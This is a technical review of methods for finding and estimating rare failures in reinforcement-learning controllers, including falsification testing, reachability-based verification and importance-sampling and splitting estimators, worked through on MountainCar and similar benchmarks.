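Lin and colleagues repeated each search 20 times on four controllers that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. The table gives the average number of tests up to the first failure, and the average time for MountainCar.

| Method | MountainCar | Time | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 444 | 2.2 s | 63 | 70 | 525 |
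| MDPFuzz | 96 | 4.7 s | 2,341 | 616 | 1,268 |
| Quality-diversity | 656 | 4.2 s | 1,617 | 567 | 1,789 |
| CureFuzz | 1,502 | 8.4 s | 2,183 | 614 | 1,117 |
| Random testing | 2,177 | 10.3 s | 492 | 533 | 1,261 |
| G-Model | over 96,000 | over 968 s | 658 | 836 | 4,008 |

Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random starts that the controller passed. MDPFuzz's average of 96 tests on MountainCar does not include these runs. The reported time appears to leave them out too, since they would take about 9 seconds at random testing's speed. Adding them brings MDPFuzz to 2,096 tests, about the same as random testing, and CureFuzz to about 3,500.

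This total somewhat overstates the tests MDPFuzz needs, because a tester could stop if the preparation turned up a failure. At this controller's failure rate, 2,000 random runs have a 67% chance of including one. If the tester stopped at the first failure, MDPFuzz would need about 1,230 tests on average, compared with an expected 1,790 for random testing. But the original design runs each preparatory start twice to measure its sensitivity, which would eliminate this advantage. Quality-diversity search comes closer to Prior Random Testing's 444 tests, needing 656 including preparation.

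The guided methods did so much worse on CartPole because every successful run earns exactly 500, so the reward doesn't show when a failure is near. On Lunar Lander, some safe starts in the middle of the range also earn low rewards and can draw the search away from the failures. MountainCar's reward is unusually helpful because runs that start close to the failing starts take more steps, and each extra step lowers the reward by one point.

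Even spacing alone cannot explain Prior Random Testing's result on MountainCar. If the tester has no idea where the failures are, each start has the same probability p of causing a failure, so no test has more than a probability p of being the first to fail. The average search therefore takes at least about 1/(2p) tests, half of what random testing needs. For this controller, that minimum is about 890 tests, twice what Prior Random Testing needed, so the guess about the hardest starts almost certainly helped. The guess was only partly right, since the failures clustered around zero velocity but near position −0.3 instead of −0.5.

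G-Model found a failure in only one of its 20 MountainCar searches, on test 23,851. The other 19 found none within 100,000 tests. Lin and colleagues report that the model's training did not converge and that it produced test cases outside the permitted range. They moved these cases to the nearest boundary, but MountainCar's failures are in the interior. The result shows that the method can perform very badly, but it doesn't establish how well a properly trained diffusion model would do.

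### Failure rate, dimension and goal

When failures are rare, random testing takes a long time only if the simulator is slow. The controller that Sinha and colleagues tested failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs, so random testing would need 62,500 tests on average to find one failure. Those tests would take about five minutes at the MountainCar speed Lin and colleagues measured, but 13 days at the CARLA speed in Kang and colleagues' study.

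Neither study tested a controller that failed less often than once in 1,800 runs, so neither shows which method would do best on the most reliable controllers.

The number of dimensions matters because a tester can cover a small test space evenly but not a large one. On MountainCar, 10,000 tests are enough to cover a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities. A test case for the humanoid has 47 numbers, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take about 140 trillion tests. Prior Random Testing still had the lowest average on the humanoid, but its lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search could be due to chance.

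Kang and colleagues attribute random testing's weaker result on CARLA to the size of the search space. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of simulation speed, because CARLA had both the most dimensions and the slowest simulator. Random testing ran only 2,377 tests on CARLA, compared with more than 600,000 on MountainCar.

The methods also differ in what they do after the first failure. Quality-diversity search keeps altering a failing start, which quickly produces more failures of the same kind but can leave other areas untested. On CartPole, it missed an entire group of failures near the left end of the track. Prior Random Testing keeps spreading out its tests, so it is more likely to find isolated failures but does not concentrate on a cluster once it has found one. Lin and colleagues suggest using it to find the first failure and another method to explore the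 surrounding area, but they have not yet tested the combination.

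## Can a proof replace testing?

Formal verification can rule out failures between test cases, which none of the methods so far can do. Most formal proofs about MountainCar controllers use *reachability analysis*, which tracks whole sets of states instead of single runs.

### Following a set of states

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the problem as finding every state a system can reach from a given starting set after one or more steps. Computing that set exactly is generally intractable when the controller is a neural network. Verification tools instead compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it, and repeat this at every step. If every state in the final set is past the flag, every run from the starting set reaches the flag.

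Suppose the car starts at rest anywhere between −0.50 and −0.48, and the controller responds with full throttle to the left. One step of the continuous version gives:

| | Leftmost position | Rightmost position | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | −0.500000 | −0.480000 | 0.020000 |
| True set after one step | −0.501677 | −0.481826 | 0.019851 |
| Simple enclosing set | −0.501826 | −0.481677 | 0.020149 |

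The simple method stores a range of positions and a range of velocities, and assumes that any position can occur with any velocity. It therefore pairs the leftmost position with the fastest leftward speed, although the car with that speed is the one that started furthest right. As a result, the enclosing set grows even while the true set shrinks.

The error is tiny after one step, but it compounds. When the car coasts from a very narrow range of starting points near the valley bottom, the enclosing set becomes about 17 times wider in 40 steps, even though the true set never becomes noticeably wider than it was at the start.

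Better tools use *Taylor models*, which Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, describe as a polynomial plus a worst-case bound on its error. The polynomial expresses each later state in terms of the starting state. In the example, the position after one step is

−0.491752 + 0.99254 × (starting position + 0.49), give or take 0.000001.

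This formula preserves the link between each start and its result, so the enclosing set shrinks almost exactly as the true one does.

### The Verisig proof

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, trained a controller for the continuous version of MountainCar and proved that it earns a reward of at least 90 from nearly all standard starting positions. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Existing tools for bounding the states a physical system can reach took differential equations as input, so the researchers rewrote the network in that form.

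Each hidden neuron applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to its input x. Verisig introduces an artificial time t and follows σ(tx) as t goes from 0 to 1. The value always starts at 0.5 and ends at σ(x), and in between it obeys

rate of change = x × σ(tx) × (1 − σ(tx)).

For a neuron with an input of 2, the value starts at 0.5, initially rises at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and ends at 0.881, which matches the neuron's output exactly.

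All the neurons in a layer evolve together, and then the system jumps to the next layer. A system that combines continuous change with jumps is a *hybrid system*. The car is also a hybrid system, because different rules apply when it hits the left wall or reaches the speed cap. Ivanov and colleagues joined the two systems and used an existing tool, Flow*, to enclose the states with Taylor models.

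The proof required dividing the starting range into pieces, because the network's output varies so much between starting points that a single large set would have produced large errors.

| Starting position | Reward of at least 90 | Maximum steps | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 to −0.40 | proved | 100 | 1,336 |
| −0.415 to −0.41 | proved | 100 | 1,424 |
| −0.42 to −0.415 | proved | 100 | 812 |
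| −0.43 to −0.42 | proved | 100 | 852 |
| −0.45 to −0.43 | proved | 100 | 886 |
| −0.48 to −0.45 | proved | 100 | 744 |
| −0.50 to −0.48 | proved | 100 | 465 |
| −0.53 to −0.50 | proved | 100 | 694 |
| −0.55 to −0.53 | proved | 100 | 670 |
| −0.57 to −0.55 | proved | 100 | 763 |
| −0.58 to −0.57 | proved | 109 | 793 |
| −0.59 to −0.58 | proved | 112 | 1,307 |
| −0.60 to −0.59 | not proved | – | – |

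The twelve successful intervals join without gaps, so the verified starting positions run from −0.59 to −0.40, with the car initially at rest. That is 95% of the standard starting range.

Not all later papers quote the range correctly. Sinha and colleagues give the same end points as the table. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also gives them in an appendix, but its main text mentions only −0.55 to −0.45. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives −0.59 to −0.45, which leaves out the table's first five intervals.

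A failed proof does not show that the controller fails, because the enclosing set contains states that no real run reaches. But when Ivanov and colleagues ran this controller from −0.60, it earned only 88. They suggest retraining it with more episodes from the unverified interval. Without further tests or proofs, the controller's failure rate on standard starts could be anything up to 5%.

The twelve proofs together took about three hours. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured on their computer, random testing could complete roughly 2.3 million MountainCar runs in that time. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1.3 in a million, with 95% confidence. The proofs also exclude failures in intervals too narrow for random testing to hit.

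### What conservatism costs

Ivanov and colleagues covered the standard starts. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, covered every position and velocity the car can have. Their network has five hidden layers of 30 neurons and chooses between pushing left, coasting and pushing right. The proof works as follows:

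1. Divide the positions and velocities into 341,523 rectangular cells.
2. For each cell, find every action that the network could choose somewhere inside it.
3. For each of these actions, calculate a polygon that contains all possible next states, and mark every cell that the polygon touches.
4. Start with the car possibly in any cell, and repeat until only states at the goal remain.

Only goal states remained, so the car reaches the goal from everywhere. The cells had to be small where the car moves slowly. If a cell's polygon touches the cell itself, the method cannot rule out that the car stays there forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer kept dividing such cells.

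In the second step, testing 100 random states in each cell took 173 seconds and missed one action in one cell. ReluVal, a tool that proves bounds on a network's output, found every action in 73 seconds. Reluplex, another such tool, took 16 hours and reported three actions that the network chooses only just outside the cells in question.

Julian and Kochenderfer then added a disturbance to the throttle, which ranges from −1 to 1. The proof succeeded for disturbances of up to 0.25. They also simulated 10,000 random starts with a disturbance that always opposed the controller's push, and the car reached the goal every time if the disturbance was below 0.5.

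Part of this gap comes from *conservatism*, the loss of precision from using sets that are too large. If a polygon overlaps even the corner of a cell, the method treats the whole cell as reachable, including states no car can reach. The next step then starts from those states too. With a large enough disturbance, the method can no longer prove that every car reaches the goal, even if every car does.

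Smaller cells would reduce the error, but halving every side multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Conservatism may not explain the whole gap, because the simulations could have missed a failing start, and a disturbance that constantly opposes the controller may not be the most harmful one. The true limit therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

Random disturbances averaging zero did not change the longest arrival time at any level, so ordinary random testing would not have revealed this limit.

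According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods, including Verisig, often had large over-approximation errors. Ivanov and colleagues report no such errors in their experiments, but on MountainCar they avoided them by splitting the starting states into small intervals.

Splitting becomes slow on larger tasks. Ivanov and colleagues also verified a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, which took about 7.5 hours for 30 steps from a starting square 10 centimetres wide. The quadrotor's network chooses among eight actions. When a set of states could lead to more than one action, the tool must follow each of them, so the number of paths can grow exponentially.

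One response is to design controllers that are easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into boxes and assign one fixed action to each, so a verifier doesn't have to bound the network's output over a range of inputs. The study cites evidence that even coarse boxes often reduce performance only slightly on standard control tasks.

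### When the position comes from a camera

The proofs above assume that the controller receives the car's exact position. Waite and colleagues instead used a second network to estimate the position from a greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels. The Verisig controller then acts on this estimate and the true velocity, since a single image does not show speed.

Enclosing every image that a camera could produce is impractical. Waite and colleagues instead used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. The tester records the largest estimation error in each run and sorts these errors by size. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the order. With 1,500 recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the new error will be no larger than the 1,426th smallest. This holds for any error distribution.

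The reachability tool then allows the position reading to be wrong by up to this bound at every step. The resulting proof is probabilistic and shows that the enclosing sets contain the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

Waite and colleagues collected 4,000 runs with starting positions between −0.55 and −0.45. They used 500 to design the bounds, 1,500 to set them and 2,000 to test them. They had trained the vision network on sharp images with different levels of contrast, but blurred the images in these runs. The blur caused much larger errors at some positions than at others, so a single bound for the whole track would have been needlessly loose for most of it.

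They therefore cut the track into regions, each with its own bound, and divided the permitted 5% violation rate among them. With seven regions and equal shares, each region's bound is the 1,491st smallest error instead of the 1,426th. Using more regions fits the bounds more closely to the local errors, but each bound must then cover a larger share of the errors in its region.

Geng and colleagues developed the method further and compared it with an earlier one that sets a separate bound for each time step. The table shows their results for regions with equal shares and for the time-based version with the smallest total width.

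| Bounds | Widest set | Total width over 90 steps | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 9.845 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 0.168 | 5.266 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 4.360 | 256 | 95.2% |
| By time step | 0.177 | 5.508 | 48 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by 21% but took more than five times as much computing. The tool must follow two cases whenever a set straddles the border between two regions, and extra regions add borders. Geng and colleagues also stress that a higher share of test runs stayed within the bounds, 95.2% against 94.2%. This difference is weak evidence, since each share has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

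Both studies compare methods by the size of the enclosing sets, and neither reports a proved reward or arrival time for the camera-based car. The proofs in the tables cover only 200 starting intervals, each 0.0001 wide, which together span a fifth of the range from which the researchers drew their runs. The 95% figure is an average over the full range, so if every violation came from that fifth, up to a quarter of the runs starting there could leave the enclosing sets.

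Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculated a probability of reaching the flag. They divided the states of the discrete version of MountainCar into 1,008 cells and collected 100 noisy images in each. They used these images to calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals for how often the vision network makes an error of each size. They then used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability under the least favourable values within those intervals.

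Peper and colleagues report that a car starting at position 0.2 with velocity 0.07, and one starting at 0.3 with velocity 0.06, each have at least a 99.91% probability of reaching the flag within 200 steps. Both cars start so fast that they would reach the flag even if the controller pushed left at every step, so the result provides almost no evidence about how well the controller or its camera works.

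Peper and colleagues acknowledge that MountainCar is difficult for their method, because large cells make the results too pessimistic and small ones make the model too big. In a simpler task, where an agent moves towards a target, the proved probability of success for the same agent was 3.6% with cells 1.0 wide and 99.98% with cells 0.5 wide. Other settings also matter, since their main results for this task range from 69% to 84%, also with cells 0.5 wide.

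They also tested whether a guarantee still applies when conditions change. On the target task, their method gave a 65% to 78% probability that the model fitted new data from the original conditions. It gave a probability of zero for ten altered environments, where the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The test covered only clear-cut cases, because the researchers left out smaller changes that they could not classify conclusively.

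### What the proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the model it analyzes. The equations printed in *Verisig* update the car's position using its old velocity, whereas Gymnasium updates the velocity first and uses the new value. With the printed equations, a coasting car near the valley bottom gains 0.75% of its swing energy on every step, enough to roughly double the energy of a small swing in 100 steps. In Gymnasium, the same car gains no energy on average. If Flow* used the equations as printed, the Verisig proof covers an easier task than Gymnasium's. Julian and Kochenderfer's calculation does use the old velocity, so their guarantee has this limitation.

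The proof also applies to only one *starting set*. Ivanov and colleagues assumed a starting velocity of exactly zero, so their verified starts form a line in the plane of positions and velocities. A car with a small random starting velocity has no chance of starting on that line, so Sinha and colleagues could find failures in a verified controller without contradicting the proof.

Geng and colleagues chose starting positions between −0.55 and −0.45 because, they note, the controller can be unstable outside that range. This instability is also compatible with the original proof, which covers runs with exact readings and does not show how much error the controller can tolerate. A tester could examine this tolerance by repeating the proof with small errors in the observations or the starting velocity. Engineers can also check whether the proof's assumptions hold while the system runs.

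The third limit is the *specification*. The Verisig proof concerns the total reward, so it does not show that the car avoids the left wall. Zolfagharian and colleagues count hitting that wall as a failure. Ivanov and colleagues say the car does reach it, and they attribute the longer computing times at both ends of the range to this.

In Julian and Kochenderfer's second example, the guarantee depended on the assumption that the pilot responds at once. They proved that a set of networks advising a pilot to climb or descend would prevent near-collisions with an aircraft in level flight, if the pilot responded at once and accelerated within certain limits. When they allowed a delay of up to three seconds, the guarantee no longer held. A pilot told to descend might keep climbing until the aircraft was above the other one. The system would then switch to advising a climb, but the pilot might only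 then begin to descend. Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the guarantee.

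## How is a one-in-100,000 failure rate estimated?

Random testing needs about 6 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1.6 in 100,000 to within 10%, and guided search does not measure the rate. The methods in this section also steer tests toward failures, but they record how strongly and correct the estimate for it.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws test cases from a *proposal distribution* that produces failures more often than the operating distribution does. A passing run still counts as 0, but a failing run x counts as its *weight* instead of 1:

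w(x) = p₀(x) / q(x),

where p₀ is the density of x under the operating distribution and q is its density under the proposal. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing runs' weights divided by the number of runs. If the proposal draws a certain test case 1,000 times too often, each failure on it counts as a thousandth.

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out. Averaged over the proposal, the value of one run is

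∫ q(x) × p₀(x)/q(x) dx = ∫ p₀(x) dx = p,

with both integrals taken over the failing test cases. This works for any proposal that can draw every failing test case the operating distribution can draw.

In an invented example, unusual starts fall into two zones, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the operating distribution. The controller fails on 10% of the starts in A, 6% of those in B and none elsewhere, so its failure rate is 1.6 in 100,000.

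A tester who knows about both zones takes 40% of the runs from A, 40% from B and 20% from elsewhere. Every run in A or B has a weight of 0.0001/0.4 = 0.00025. In 1,000 runs, about 40 fail in A and 24 in B, which gives an estimated failure rate of 64 × 0.00025 / 1,000 = 1.6 in 100,000. The standard error is 12% of the estimate. Random testing would need 4.3 million runs to match that precision.

A second tester knows only about A, and draws 80% of the runs from A and 20% from the operating distribution. About 80 runs fail, each with a weight of 0.000125, which gives an estimate of 1.0 in 100,000. The usual 95% interval is 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000, which excludes the true rate, and the tester cannot detect the problem from the results.

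The second tester's estimate is still unbiased. About once in 830 repetitions of the whole test, a run fails in B. That run has a weight of 5, which raises the estimate to about 500 in 100,000. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate, but a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get the underestimate.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem, that a bad proposal can produce many failures with moderate weights, so the variance looks reliable. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates a theorem on how many samples importance sampling needs. With fewer, the estimate is very likely to be well below the true probability, because the test cases that have most of the weight have not yet come up.

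The ideal proposal draws only failing test cases, in proportion to their operating density. Every weight then equals the failure probability p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires knowing p and the failure region in advance, so practical methods try to approximate it in stages.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts from a simple proposal, often the operating distribution itself, and improves it in rounds:

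1. Run a batch of test cases drawn from the current proposal.
2. Sort the runs by safety score and set a temporary threshold that, say, the worst 10% fail.
3. Fit a new proposal to those runs, counting each by its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then estimate p from the weighted failures.

For a normal distribution, the fit in step 3 is just the weighted mean and variance. Suppose that starting velocities are normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the controller fails whenever the velocity is above 0.04. The failure rate is then 3.2 in 100,000. With very large batches, the rounds would go like this:

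| Round | Mean of proposal | Standard deviation | Temporary threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0128 |
| 2 | 0.0175 | 0.0041 | 0.0228 |
| 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0031 | 0.0303 |
| 4 | 0.0331 | 0.0026 | 0.0365 |
| 5 | 0.0389 | 0.0023 | 0.0400 |

The final fit has a mean of 0.0423 and a standard deviation of 0.0022. It matches the failing starts as closely as a normal distribution can, but it is a risky proposal distribution. A failing start near the mean has a weight of about 0.00003, while one at 0.055 has a weight of about 2, roughly 70,000 times larger. The proposal almost never draws a start that far from the mean, but a single such draw would ruin the estimate.

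The variance of this estimate is infinite. It depends on the integral of p₀²/q over the failing test cases. If σ is the standard deviation of the operating distribution p₀ and s is that of the proposal q, then p₀² falls off like exp(−x²/σ²) and q like exp(−x²/2s²). The ratio shrinks in the tail only if s² is more than half of σ². Here s² is about a twentieth of σ², so the ratio grows in the tail and the integral diverges.

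Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, build this condition into their method. They sample from a mixture of several normal distributions and prove that the variance is finite if every component has more than half the operating distribution's variance in every direction. Their method first moves the mixture toward the failures, relaxing this limit when progress stalls, and then restores the limit for the final fit. They report that it often outperforms older methods, especially in high dimensions and when there are several separate failure regions. The proof applies only when the operating distribution is normal, and Lorek and colleagues stress that a finite variance can still be too large for the number of runs available.

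A wide proposal distribution also helps avoid missed regions. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) start with a heavy-tailed distribution, which often draws extreme test cases, and gradually replace it with a narrower one. Their method, Safe-ICE, begins with 20 mixture components and removes unnecessary ones.

Safe-ICE was tested on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. In the hardest setting, an existing cross-entropy method with three components was off by 24% on average over 50 repetitions, although its estimates typically varied by only 7%. It kept missing the easily overlooked region, so it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Doubling the number of components raised its error to 31%, compared with 8% for Safe-ICE.

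### Multilevel splitting

Splitting avoids fitting a proposal altogether. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones, using a series of thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … that ends at the real threshold γ:

P(f(X) ≤ γ) = P(f(X) ≤ L₁) × P(f(X) ≤ L₂ | f(X) ≤ L₁) × … × P(f(X) ≤ γ | f(X) ≤ last L).

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use an adaptive version that picks the thresholds as it goes. It starts with a population of random test cases and repeats three steps:

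1. Discard the safest 10%, and set the next threshold at the score that separates them from the rest.
2. Replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
3. Move each copy by a series of small random changes, rejecting any change that lifts its score above the threshold.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9. To get down to 1.6 in 100,000, the number of rounds has to be

ln(0.000016) / ln(0.9) = −11.04 / −0.105 ≈ 105.

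After 104 rounds the product is 1.74 in 100,000, and multiplying it by a last factor of 0.92 gives an estimated failure rate of about 1.6 in 100,000. Discarding half the population each round would take only 16 rounds, but each factor would be harder to estimate precisely.

The third step is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which explores a distribution by taking random steps and accepting or rejecting each one. The acceptance rule also takes account of the operating density, so the copies spread out as random test cases below the threshold would. If they spread out fully, every round would be like a fresh random sample. With N test cases, the relative mean-square error would then be about

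105 × (0.1/0.9) / N ≈ 11.6/N,

compared with 62,500/N for random testing. Norden and colleagues give the general rule: the error grows with log(1/p) for splitting and with 1/p for random testing. A round of splitting does cost extra simulations, because every attempted change needs a new run.

Splitting can't find a failure region that no member of its population is heading toward. If the early survivors all lie on one side of the valley and the copies can't cross to the other side, later rounds only refine the estimate for that side.

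### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual tilt. Their method multiplies the operating density of each test case by a factor that depends on its score:

- 1 if the run fails
- exp(−β × (f(x) − γ)) if it passes.

When β is zero, this is the operating distribution. As β grows, safe test cases become rarer until almost only failures remain. With a threshold of 90, the factors for three runs are:

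| Total reward | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 (failure) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 95 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

The average of this factor over the operating distribution is the *normalising constant*, Z. It is 1 when β is zero and approaches p as β grows. The method raises β in K stages and estimates how much Z shrinks at each one:

p = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of the final population that fails).

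The method chooses each β so that Z falls to roughly 0.3 times its previous value. After nine stages, Z would be 0.3⁹, or 1.97 in 100,000, and 81% of the population would be failures.

Unlike splitting, neural bridge sampling uses the gradient of the safety score to move its test cases. The gradient shows how a small change in a test case would affect its score. The technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats a test case as a ball rolling over a landscape. The operating density shapes the landscape, and the tilt adds a slope toward lower scores. The ball gets a random push, rolls for a while and stops at a new test case, which the method accepts or rejects.

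Pushing every test case straight down the gradient would be simpler. This finds failures but crowds the test cases together, and correcting for the crowding requires second derivatives of the simulation. Moving the test cases like rolling balls avoids this distortion, because the motion preserves volume in the combined space of position and speed.

*Estimating each ratio.* The method compares the populations before and after a stage by way of a "bridge" distribution halfway between them. Let r(x) be the new factor divided by the old one. The ratio of normalising constants is

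(average of √r over the old population) / (average of 1/√r over the new population).

If r is 1 for 20% of the test cases in the old population and 0.125 for the rest, the true ratio is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. In the new population, two-thirds of the test cases have r = 1 and one-third have r = 0.125, so the formula also gives 0.483/1.609 = 0.3. Using both populations reduces the error, provided they overlap.

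To increase the overlap, the method warps each population into something close to a standard normal distribution. It does this by training a *normalising flow*, a neural network that reshapes a distribution and can reverse the reshaping exactly. Reshaping does not change the normalising constants, so their ratio stays the same while the two populations become more alike. The reshaped space is also easier to explore, because long, curved regions become rounder.

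### The MountainCar experiment

Sinha and colleagues tried the method on the controller that Ivanov and colleagues had verified. They drew starting positions uniformly from the verified range and added a starting velocity drawn from N(0, 10⁻⁴). They do not say whether 10⁻⁴ is a variance or a standard deviation, but elsewhere they write the standard normal distribution as N(0, I), where the second entry is a covariance matrix. By that convention, the starting velocity has a variance of 10⁻⁴ and a standard deviation of 0.01, a seventh of the car's top speed.

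A total reward of 90 or less counted as a failure. The rate of 1.6 in 100,000 from their 50 million random runs served as the true value for comparing four methods:

- neural bridge sampling
- the same method without warping
- adaptive multilevel splitting
- random testing.

All four had about the same number of simulations. For neural bridge sampling with a population of N, K stages and T moves per stage, the cost is

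N × (1 + K × T) + 2 × K × N.

The last term is the number of simulations used for warping. With N = 1,000, K = 10 and T = 8, the total is 81,000 + 20,000 = 101,000 simulations. Without warping, the method could make ten moves per stage for the same total. Splitting had a population of 910 and ten moves per copy, for a total of about 96,000 simulations.

Each method produced ten independent estimates. The relative mean-square error is the average of (estimate/true rate − 1)², and its square root gives the typical error as a percentage.

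| Method | Relative mean-square error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural bridge sampling | 0.0945 | 31% |
| Random testing | 0.2410 | 49% |
| Without warping | 0.3856 | 62% |
| Splitting | 0.5424 | 74% |

#### Why splitting did badly

Splitting would have had an error of about 0.013 with a population of 910 if its copies had spread out fully, but its actual error on MountainCar was over 40 times larger. On an artificial two-dimensional problem in the same study, where the failures fill two simple corners, its error was 0.016, very close to the ideal. The large error therefore comes from how the method worked on MountainCar, not from the chain of probabilities.

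Sinha and colleagues blame the irregular, sharply curved shape of the failure region. In a thin, curved strip, the method rejects most long steps because they land outside the strip. Short steps stay inside but leave each copy close to its parent. After a hundred rounds of discarding and copying, much of the population may descend from a few early test cases, in which case the 910 test cases provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

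Gradients alone helped only a little, because a ball rolling along a curved strip soon hits the side. Warping cut the error by a factor of four. Sinha and colleagues had tuned neural bridge sampling on the artificial problem and taken splitting's discard rate from earlier work, so neither method was tuned for MountainCar. More moves per copy might have helped splitting, but would have taken more computation.

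#### What ten trials can establish

In theory, with 101,000 runs and an expected 1.616 failures, random testing should have a relative mean-square error of 1/1.616, or about 0.62. Sinha and colleagues measured 0.24. Random testing would produce an error this low in about 4% of experiments with ten trials, so they probably got a lucky set.

The paper reports that splitting and the unwarped method performed even worse than random testing. But both had errors below 0.62, so the experiment does not show that either is worse in general.

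Neural bridge sampling's lead is much less likely to be due to chance, because random testing would score 0.0945 or lower only about once in 900 such experiments. The lead is also larger than it appears in the table, since 0.62 is 6.5 times 0.0945.

Random testing would need about 660,000 runs instead of 101,000 to reach the same accuracy. Those 660,000 runs take less than an hour on MountainCar, so the saving hardly justifies training a series of normalising flows. Neural bridge sampling also needs gradients from the simulator or from a surrogate. On the artificial problem, where failures were about a quarter as common, the same theoretical comparison gives a nearly 500-fold gain. The saving therefore depends heavily on the shape of the failure region as well as on how rare failures are.

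### Steering at every step

All of these examples choose a test case before the run begins. If random disturbances occur at every step, the weight of a run is a product:

w = (p₀/q at step 1) × (p₀/q at step 2) × … × (p₀/q at the last step).

Importance weights become unstable over long episodes because they multiply a likelihood ratio for every step. If the tester shifts a normal disturbance by a fifth of its standard deviation at each step, the relative variance of the weights is exp(0.04 × number of steps) − 1. This is about 54 after 100 steps and more than 10¹⁷ after 999, the length of a full continuous MountainCar episode. The proposal distribution should therefore depend on the current state, so that it shifts the disturbance only when the shift matters.

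*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents accelerated policy evaluation, a method that learns the probability of failure from each state. It then scales each disturbance's probability in proportion to the risk of failure that follows it. Suppose two disturbances are equally likely, and the probability of failure is 0.3% after one and 0.1% after the other. The probability of failure from the current state is the average, 0.2%. The method draws the riskier disturbance 75% of the time, with a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and the other 25% of the time, with a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. Risk times weight is 0.2% in both cases, so the choice of disturbance adds no variance. The learned probabilities are poor estimates at first, and the method corrects them after every step instead of waiting for the run to end.

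The hardest test was a simulated road junction with a true crash rate of 1.7 in a million. After about 1,000 runs, the learned disturbances caused a crash in 75% of runs. The five estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. The average is the right order of magnitude and took far fewer runs than random testing would need to produce even one crash, but any single estimate could be badly wrong.

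A cross-entropy method gave worse and more misleading results. It caused crashes even more often, yet its estimates of the failure rate were close to zero and barely varied. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on a few kinds of crash. Its average error was still smaller than that of their own method, because an estimate of zero is off by exactly the true rate. A method can therefore have a low average error while dangerously underestimating the failure rate.

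On Lunar Lander, where the failure rate was 1.3 in 1,000, the paper's method had a standard deviation of 1.28 in 1,000, compared with 0.42 in 1,000 for random testing. The paper's text nevertheless states that its method had the lower variance. Random testing is hard to improve on when failures are this common.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, tested a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it for 20 steps. The pendulum can fall left or right. With continuous forces, the failure rate was about 2 in 100,000. They trained neural networks to choose the forces from the pendulum's current state, using two methods adapted from reinforcement learning. One adjusts the network directly, and the other learns the probability of failure first. The baseline was a cross-entropy method that ignored the state. The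 table gives the average relative error over ten repetitions of 50,000 runs, with its standard deviation. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Method | 1 proposal | 2 proposals | 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −52% ± 5% | −25% ± 21% | −5% ± 48% |
| Direct adjustment | −51% ± 2% | −4% ± 12% | +2% ± 27% |
| Learned failure probability | −56% ± 33% | −19% ± 31% | −20% ± 37% |

With a single proposal, direct adjustment learned to topple the pendulum in only one direction, so it estimated half of the true failure rate, with little variation between runs. Two proposals each specialised in a different direction, which removed most of the bias. In practice, the tester doesn't know how many kinds of failure there are. The tester can add proposals until the estimate stops rising, but this can still miss a kind of failure that is hard to reach.

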